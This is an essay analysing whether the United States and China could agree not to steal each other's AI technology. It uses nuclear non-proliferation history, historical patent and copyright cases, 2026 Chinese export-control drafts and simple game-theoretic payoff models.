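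The evidence is mixed on whether civil nuclear assistance restrained weapons programmes. In 1963 John F. Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear states might grow enormously within a decade. Today there are nine, although around 40 countries have the capability. Among the studies that Stafford and Trager review, Matthew Fuhrmann finds that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons finds that the prospect of civil nuclear technology persuaded some states to join. Stafford and Trager also credit civil assistance with helping to persuade Egypt and Ukraine to go without nuclear weapons. Alliances also help explain the low total, since a country under American protection has less need of its own bomb.

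Nuclear assistance can also bring a country closer to a weapon. Studies by Fuhrmann, by Matthew Kroenig, and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow suggest that states that receive it are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually get them. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. According to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022), scholars still argue over whether the system built around the IAEA has done more harm than good, though most want some kind of non-proliferation regime.

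Part of the correlation may run the other way, because governments that already want a bomb have a reason to ask for reactors. The findings are still compatible, since civil technology makes a weapon easier to build while the conditions attached to it make a government less likely to try. After India's 1974 test, most of the main suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and Gibbons credits this conditional help with bringing states into the treaty. Chinese users who reach American models through proxies are in something like India's position before the test, because they get much of the benefit and nobody has asked their government for a promise in return.

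The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a leader can neglect part of its side of a bargain without wrecking it. Civil nuclear cooperation has continued for more than half a century, but the promise to disarm has no timetable, and the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, all still have their weapons. Most of the other parties have stayed in anyway, partly because the inspections also reassure them about their neighbours. A two-party pledge on theft would give China no such reassurance, so China would have less reason to tolerate an American failure to deliver.

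Enforcement would be harder as well. The IAEA can inspect, and its board can refer a suspected breach to the United Nations Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains. These powers did not stop North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In a dispute over stolen AI, the United States and China could both veto Security Council action, so each would have to enforce the pledge by withholding its own side of the bargain.

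The United States also offered a nuclear bargain directly to its main rival. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put nuclear technology under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, contrasts this failure with the later treaty, citing an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop weapons spreading to anyone else. Washington and Moscow were then bargaining together with other countries, whereas a no-theft pledge would have Washington and Beijing bargaining with each other. Beijing could object, as Moscow did in 1946, that the leader was asking it to accept second place.

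## Do the positions reverse as capabilities converge?

China may not stay in second place, and a government that expects to catch up has less reason to resent a pledge that protects whoever is ahead. If the gap narrowed, China could gain less from stealing and have more secrets of its own to protect. It might also overtake the United States, and the pledge would then require Washington to give up the more valuable thefts. These changes need not happen together, because a state can start guarding its technology while it is still well behind, and a small gap doesn't mean that the trailing state is about to take the lead.

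### The bargain at small gaps

In the numerical example, the follower closes 80% of the gap each year by stealing, the leader takes 0.5 units' worth in return, and each side spends 0.7 on guards and spies. If the gap is g months, the follower's yearly total without a pledge is

0.8g − 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.8g − 1.2

and the leader's is

0.5 − 0.8g − 0.7 = −0.8g − 0.2.

With a six-month gap, the totals are the original 3.6 for the leader and −5.0 for the follower. The follower's total rises to zero when the gap narrows to 1.5 months. Below that, the follower is better off signing even if the leader offers nothing, because it gains less from stealing than it loses to the leader's theft and its own spending.

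| Gap in months | Follower's yearly total without a pledge | Leader's yearly total without a pledge | Lowest workable detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +3.6 | −5.0 | 57%, with a concession |
| 3 | +1.2 | −2.6 | 21%, with a concession |
| 2 | +0.4 | −1.8 | 12%, with a concession |
| 1 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 14%, without one |
| 0.625 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 3%, without one |

At one month, both sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual theft costs the follower 0.4 a year and the leader 1.0, while a pledge would leave both at 0. But each would still gain by stealing while the other refrained (0.5 for the follower and 0.2 for the leader). At six months, the threat of a return to mutual theft could not deter the follower, because it preferred mutual theft. Now it can. A follower that steals for a year gains 0.5, and if the leader catches it, it loses 0.4 in every later year, which is worth 3.6 today.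 It therefore keeps an unpaid pledge if 3.6p ≥ 0.5, or p ≥ 14%. (The figure at two months is slightly lower because the follower there is also risking its concession.)

As the gap narrows, the follower becomes willing to sign slightly before it becomes willing to comply. At a gap of 1.45 months, it would sign without payment but would still cheat, even if detection were certain, because it would lose so little from a return to mutual theft. Certain detection would deter it only if the gap fell below about 1.4 months. If both sides kept paying for their guards after signing, the follower would sign without payment only at a gap of less than one month.

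At 0.625 months, each side takes 0.5 from the other and their positions are equal. Below that, the leader takes more than it loses, though both still prefer the pledge. Signing saves each side 0.7 units a year, so in general a side needs a concession only if it steals over 0.7 units a year more than it loses to theft.

These thresholds depend on two simplifications. In the example, the value of theft is proportional to the gap, but halving the gap cuts the value of a single stolen model by three-quarters. If all theft worked that way, the follower would sign unpaid at a gap of three months. The example also allows only one round of theft a year, but a leader that is one month ahead may have something new to steal every few weeks. A follower that could steal twice a year at no extra cost would gain 0.4 a year from mutual theft at a gap of one month, and would again want payment to sign.

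Most measurements put China four to eight months behind, a gap well above any of these thresholds. Even if V4 matched two-month-old American models, as DeepSeek claimed, the follower would still need 0.4 a year.

### If a month becomes worth more

The example also assumes that a month's lead is worth the same however advanced AI becomes. That seems wrong near a decisive milestone, such as a system that can take over most AI research. A developer that reached it a month early might use the month to pull further ahead.

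Suppose a month's progress becomes worth five times as much, while guards and spies cost the same. At a gap of one month, the follower now steals 4.0 a year, loses 2.5 to theft and spends 0.7, so it gains 0.8 a year from mutual theft. It again needs a concession to sign, even though the gap is a sixth of its original size. It would sign without one only if the gap were below 0.8 months.

The pledge is also harder to keep. The follower gains 3.7 from a year of cheating. The leader, which had little reason to cheat before, could gain 2.2 by stealing in secret while still making its yearly concession. Deterring both takes a detection probability of about 47% and a concession of about 1.7 a year.

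Both sides would still be tempted to cheat if their positions were equal. Each would gain 2.2 from a year's cheating, while restraint would gain it only the 0.7 it saves on guards and spies. An unpaid pledge between them would need a detection probability of 35% to hold. If a month were worth more than 13 times as much as in the original example, the pledge would fail even if detection were certain.

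In reality, both governments would probably spend more on guards and spies as the stakes rose, so a pledge would save them more. If that spending also rose fivefold, the follower would still sign without payment at a gap of 1.5 months. But a government that expects to reach a decisive capability within a year or two may be willing to spend almost anything to get there first, and it would not sign a pledge to save money on spies. A closing gap therefore makes a pledge easier only if neither side thinks the race is almost over.

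### When copying countries started protecting foreigners

Countries that copied foreign work have often started protecting it once they had work of their own to protect. The first federal copyright law in the United States, in 1790, covered only citizens and residents, and American publishers freely reprinted British books. Congress first protected foreign authors in 1891, and only those whose own countries protected Americans. By then American writers were selling abroad and had long complained that they could not compete at home with British novels on which publishers paid no royalties. Congress also protected American printers by requiring foreign books to be typeset in the United States to qualify for copyright.

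American patent law changed in the same direction. From 1836 a citizen paid $30 to apply for a patent and a British subject paid $500. Congress largely ended the discrimination in 1861.

The Netherlands abolished patents in 1869 and restored them in 1912, when a 1910 law took effect. Philips started making light bulbs there in 1891 without having to worry about foreign inventors' patents. Switzerland had no lasting national patent law until 1888, and that law covered only inventions that could be shown in a physical model, which excluded chemical processes. Swiss companies kept copying German dyes until a new law covered such processes in 1907. Eric Schiff describes both cases in *Industrialization without National Patents* (1971).

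The Swiss case is weaker support for the idea that followers change position on their own. Swiss chemical firms were already inventing a good deal by 1907, but Germany had also threatened tariffs on Swiss dyes. Self-interest and German pressure both favored the change, so it is hard to tell how long self-interest alone would have taken to produce it.

Yongmin Chen and Thitima Puttitanun report a more general pattern in *Intellectual property rights and innovation in developing countries* (2005). In their model, a government weighs the benefit of letting its companies copy foreign technology cheaply against the benefit of encouraging inventors at home. In data on 64 developing countries, protection followed a U shape, weakening as countries grew richer and then strengthening. A plausible reason is that a very poor country can copy little, so it gains little from weak protection. It gains more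 as its companies become able to imitate, until enough of them invent things that strong protection benefits it more.

The countries in that sample were all developing, so protection started rising long before they reached the technological frontier. China is well past that stage. It has had a patent law since 1985, and since 2011 its patent office has received more applications than any other. American complaints about Chinese theft continued throughout. A patent law lets inventors sue competitors in the country's own courts, but it doesn't stop the government from spying abroad. History therefore supports the view that China will want more protection for its own technology as it catches up, but it gives much less evidence about whether China will stop taking other people's.

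### What China has started to guard

In the weeks before 8 July 2026, China's commerce ministry led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, released or not. One person familiar with the talks said officials had also discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes all this to three unnamed people. China had already taken public steps in the same direction. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.

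On 16 October, the ministry then published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies had to start registering certain transfers abroad that day, though public comments on the draft stayed open until 15 November.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a close reading of the draft by a newsletter on Chinese technology, explains which models would need an export licence. A developer would need one to send abroad the weights, source code or training methods of a model that meets any of three tests:

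- its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

Epoch AI estimates that no released Chinese model had passed the computing test by 20 October. Only four had passed the parameter test, among them Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The scope is uncertain, because The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the parameter test applies to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger the country. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters, so the rule would probably affect the next generation of flagship models far more than the current one.

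The draft exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so a Chinese company could rent out a powerful model worldwide while keeping its weights in China, much as OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs at home. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, which, as ChinaTalk points out, gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect.

Beijing has not ended open release. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration for publishing models and licensing them overseas, according to a state media account cited by *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warned in August against reading too much into Xi Jinping's July call for open source, because the same speech also asked for security and control. He thinks Beijing has not yet decided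 how to balance openness with control. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the October draft as showing that Beijing could stop the outflow if it chose.

In November, Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Tencent and Moonshot AI still release models, but have weakened the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

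Theft may not be the main concern behind these moves. The commerce ministry justified the draft partly by citing the danger of AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself, and Alibaba may simply want to charge for its best model. ChinaTalk, however, sorts the controls on frontier models, chip designs and memory chips among those that seem mainly about intellectual property, and quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi tied intellectual property protection to national security. For a no-theft pledge, the motive matters less than the result, because a foreign intelligence service might want to copy any model weights that a company keeps at home, whatever the company's reason.

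Official complaints that foreigners are taking Chinese AI are much weaker evidence. The commerce ministry brought up American distillation of Chinese models in September mainly to accuse Washington of double standards. The same statement called distillation a common practice for "mutual learning" (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026), and a government that wanted protection from distillation would not describe it that way. The same month, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that foreign intelligence agencies were using AI tools to collect trade secrets and key national data, but he did not say that anyone had stolen a Chinese model (The New Indian Express, *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*).

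If China keeps closing its best models, the bargain could change well before the gap does. Under the narrow pledge, which allows distillation, the follower gives up 2.0 units a year at a six-month gap. It needs a concession of 0.8 because the leader can take only 0.5 from it. If the leader could take 1.3, the follower would break even without a concession, but it would still have no reason to keep its word because it would lose nothing by returning to mutual theft. If each side could take 2.0 from the other, a pledge without a concession would last with a detection probability of 27%.

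American spies probably could not find much worth stealing in Chinese laboratories today. The weights of a model six months behind the frontier are of little use to OpenAI or Google, though they might matter a great deal to the NSA if the model were good at hacking. Training methods that save computing are worth more, and spies would have more to gain if Chinese developers stopped publishing these methods as well.

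### Why a pause gets harder between near equals

For agreements to pause AI development, convergence has the opposite effect. In Gan's model, the leader and follower both stop improving their AI systems, and each worries that the other will secretly restart. The leader is protected by the time it has to respond before the follower catches up, which Gan calls the response window. More monitoring makes up for a shorter window, but costs more.

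Two limits decide whether the agreement can hold. Monitoring has to find cheats often enough to deter them, and the required rate is 0.383 divided by the window in months. The 0.383 measures how tempting a secret restart is, given Gan's invented payoffs. Monitoring also can't cost more than each country gains by cooperating. That gain is 1.5, and a rate of one finding a month costs 27, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Together the limits require a window of at least

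0.383 ÷ 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months.

The window starts at 12 months and, because computing power keeps growing during the pause, falls below 6.9 months after month 18.9.

Gan then makes the two countries more alike by giving the follower the leader's computing power while keeping it six months behind. The follower now catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost of monitoring, the two countries would never sign. If monitoring cost half as much, they could start a pause, since the shortest workable window would then be about 3.5 months.

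China probably lies between these cases. The Federal Reserve's computing figures imply that China does AI research at about 43% of the American speed. In the version of Gan's model where the follower works at 42% of the leader's speed, the window starts at 7.6 months and cooperation lasts only 2.5 months.

Two countries with equally good models have no window in the original sense, because a secret restart puts the cheater ahead at once. They can reach an agreement only if a small lead isn't decisive. Cooperation could last about a year if a decisive lead required the equivalent of 12 months' progress, but the two would never agree if it required only six. Stafford and Trager similarly found that a follower one step behind refused to give up its research because it had a good chance of winning.

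Convergence helps cooperation in one respect, by raising the share of strategic control that the follower expects from a race. Gan assumes that each country would end up with half if both raced, in which case cooperation can last until month 18.9. If the follower expects 55%, cooperation can last until month 25.7, because a pause preserves the shares the countries would have in a race and a bigger share is worth more when less of the world is at risk. If the leader expects 55%, cooperation ends at month 10.8. China might therefore be easier to cooperate with if it were more confident in its prospects, as long as it did not also have the chips to catch up quickly.

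The results for pauses and theft differ because a country that breaks a pause relies on its own laboratories, which are most dangerous when it is close behind the leader. Breaking a no-theft pledge means taking what the leader has, and there is less to take when the gap is small. Similarly, in Gan's diffusion equation, learning from the leader stops once the two countries are level.

Late in a race, the difference could disappear. A follower with plenty of chips might steal one model to catch up and then win through its own research. The leader might also discover the theft too late to respond. In the theft example, the punishment for cheating is years of renewed mutual theft, which is little deterrent if the race is over by then. With a one-month gap, an unpaid pledge needed a detection probability of only 14%. But if there were an even chance each year that somebody would win the race for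 good, the follower at that same gap would cheat even if it were sure to be caught.

### Leads that differ by field

China is already ahead in some technologies, and its most visible lead in AI is in cheap open models. MacCarthy lists Airbnb, Perplexity, DoorDash and the legal services firm Harvey among American users of Chinese models, and cites an estimate that these models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter. But this lead wins China customers without giving it secrets to protect, because American companies have no need to steal models they can download.

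China has more to protect in manufacturing. In recent years its export-control catalogue has added processing methods for rare earths, magnets and batteries, according to ChinaTalk, and the October draft adds 12 solar technologies and five biomedical ones. A pledge that covered theft of these as well as AI would be more balanced between the two countries. Suppose American thieves could take 3.0 units a year from Chinese companies in these fields, Chinese thieves could take 0.2 from American ones, and spending on guards and spies stayed the same. China would then gain 0.8 a year from mutual theft instead of 3.6, and the United States would lose 2.2 instead of 5.0. An American concession worth between 0.8 and 2.2 a year would make the pledge acceptable to both.

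It is unclear whether Beijing thinks the United States would steal these things, which weakens the argument. Washington has long maintained that its intelligence agencies do not take trade secrets to help American companies. If that is true and Beijing believes it, an American promise not to steal gives China nothing. Chen's complaint about trade secrets suggests that Beijing does not entirely believe it, or at least does not want to say that it does. The United States could also get know-how by other means, such as hiring Chinese engineers, which a workable pledge would allow. Factory know-how is also hard to trace, so a wider pledge would be fairer in its terms but harder to enforce.

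### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

A state that might lead in a few years has a reason to accept a rule that favours leaders. If the gap in the example always stayed at six months, the present follower would sign without a concession if the two states had at least a 29% chance of swapping places each year, or about one change of lead every three and a half years.

Keeping the pledge requires more uncertainty about who will lead than signing it does, because whichever power is behind in a given year still gains 4.5 by cheating. The chance of the two powers trading places would have to be at least 34% a year if cheating were always detected, and at least 46% if the probability of detection were 75%.

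American developers built every frontier model on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025. That record alone doesn't show that the lead is secure, since a lead with a 29% chance of changing hands each year would last three years about one time in three. But the United States also has about five times as much high-end AI computing as China, and while that remains true, a yearly chance of losing the lead above 29% looks implausible. Uncertainty about who will lead could reduce the concession that China asks for without removing the need for one.

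Disagreement about who will lead might make a pledge easier to reach than shared uncertainty would. If Beijing expects to take the lead soon and Washington expects to keep it for good, each expects to be the main target of theft. Both should then want a pledge, and they could sign without either compensating the other. Trouble would come later if the lead did not change hands, because Beijing would be giving up 3.6 a year for protection it did not need.

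Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September that the Chinese can "never get ahead", AP reported. He also warned that if China did lead in AI, nothing else would matter, and that even America's huge defence budget could not make up for it, according to *中国商务部：蒸馏是AI领域通行做法 不应被政治化* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The two remarks are consistent if he thinks the danger is unlikely but enormous. But a government that values the lead so highly is like the leader for whom each month is worth five times as much, and a rival that shares its view will find theft tempting even when the gap is small.

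In Gan's model, a follower that does its own research as well as copying can pass the leader if the leader slows down enough, so the model does not support the word "never". In his main calibration, the leader stays ahead as long as it moves at least 13% as fast as it could. Against a follower that works at 42% of the leader's speed, that minimum would rise to 42%. The claim therefore depends on the United States neither pausing for long nor losing its advantage in chips.

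Beijing does not accept that it depends on American models. After the September accusations, a foreign ministry spokesperson told reporters that China's AI progress came from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", AP reported. If so, China would give up little by promising not to copy American technology and should ask for little in return. Bessent's remark suggests that the United States should also offer little, because a leader has less to fear from theft if theft cannot help a rival overtake it. Public statements are therefore a poor guide to what each government would demand or concede in private.
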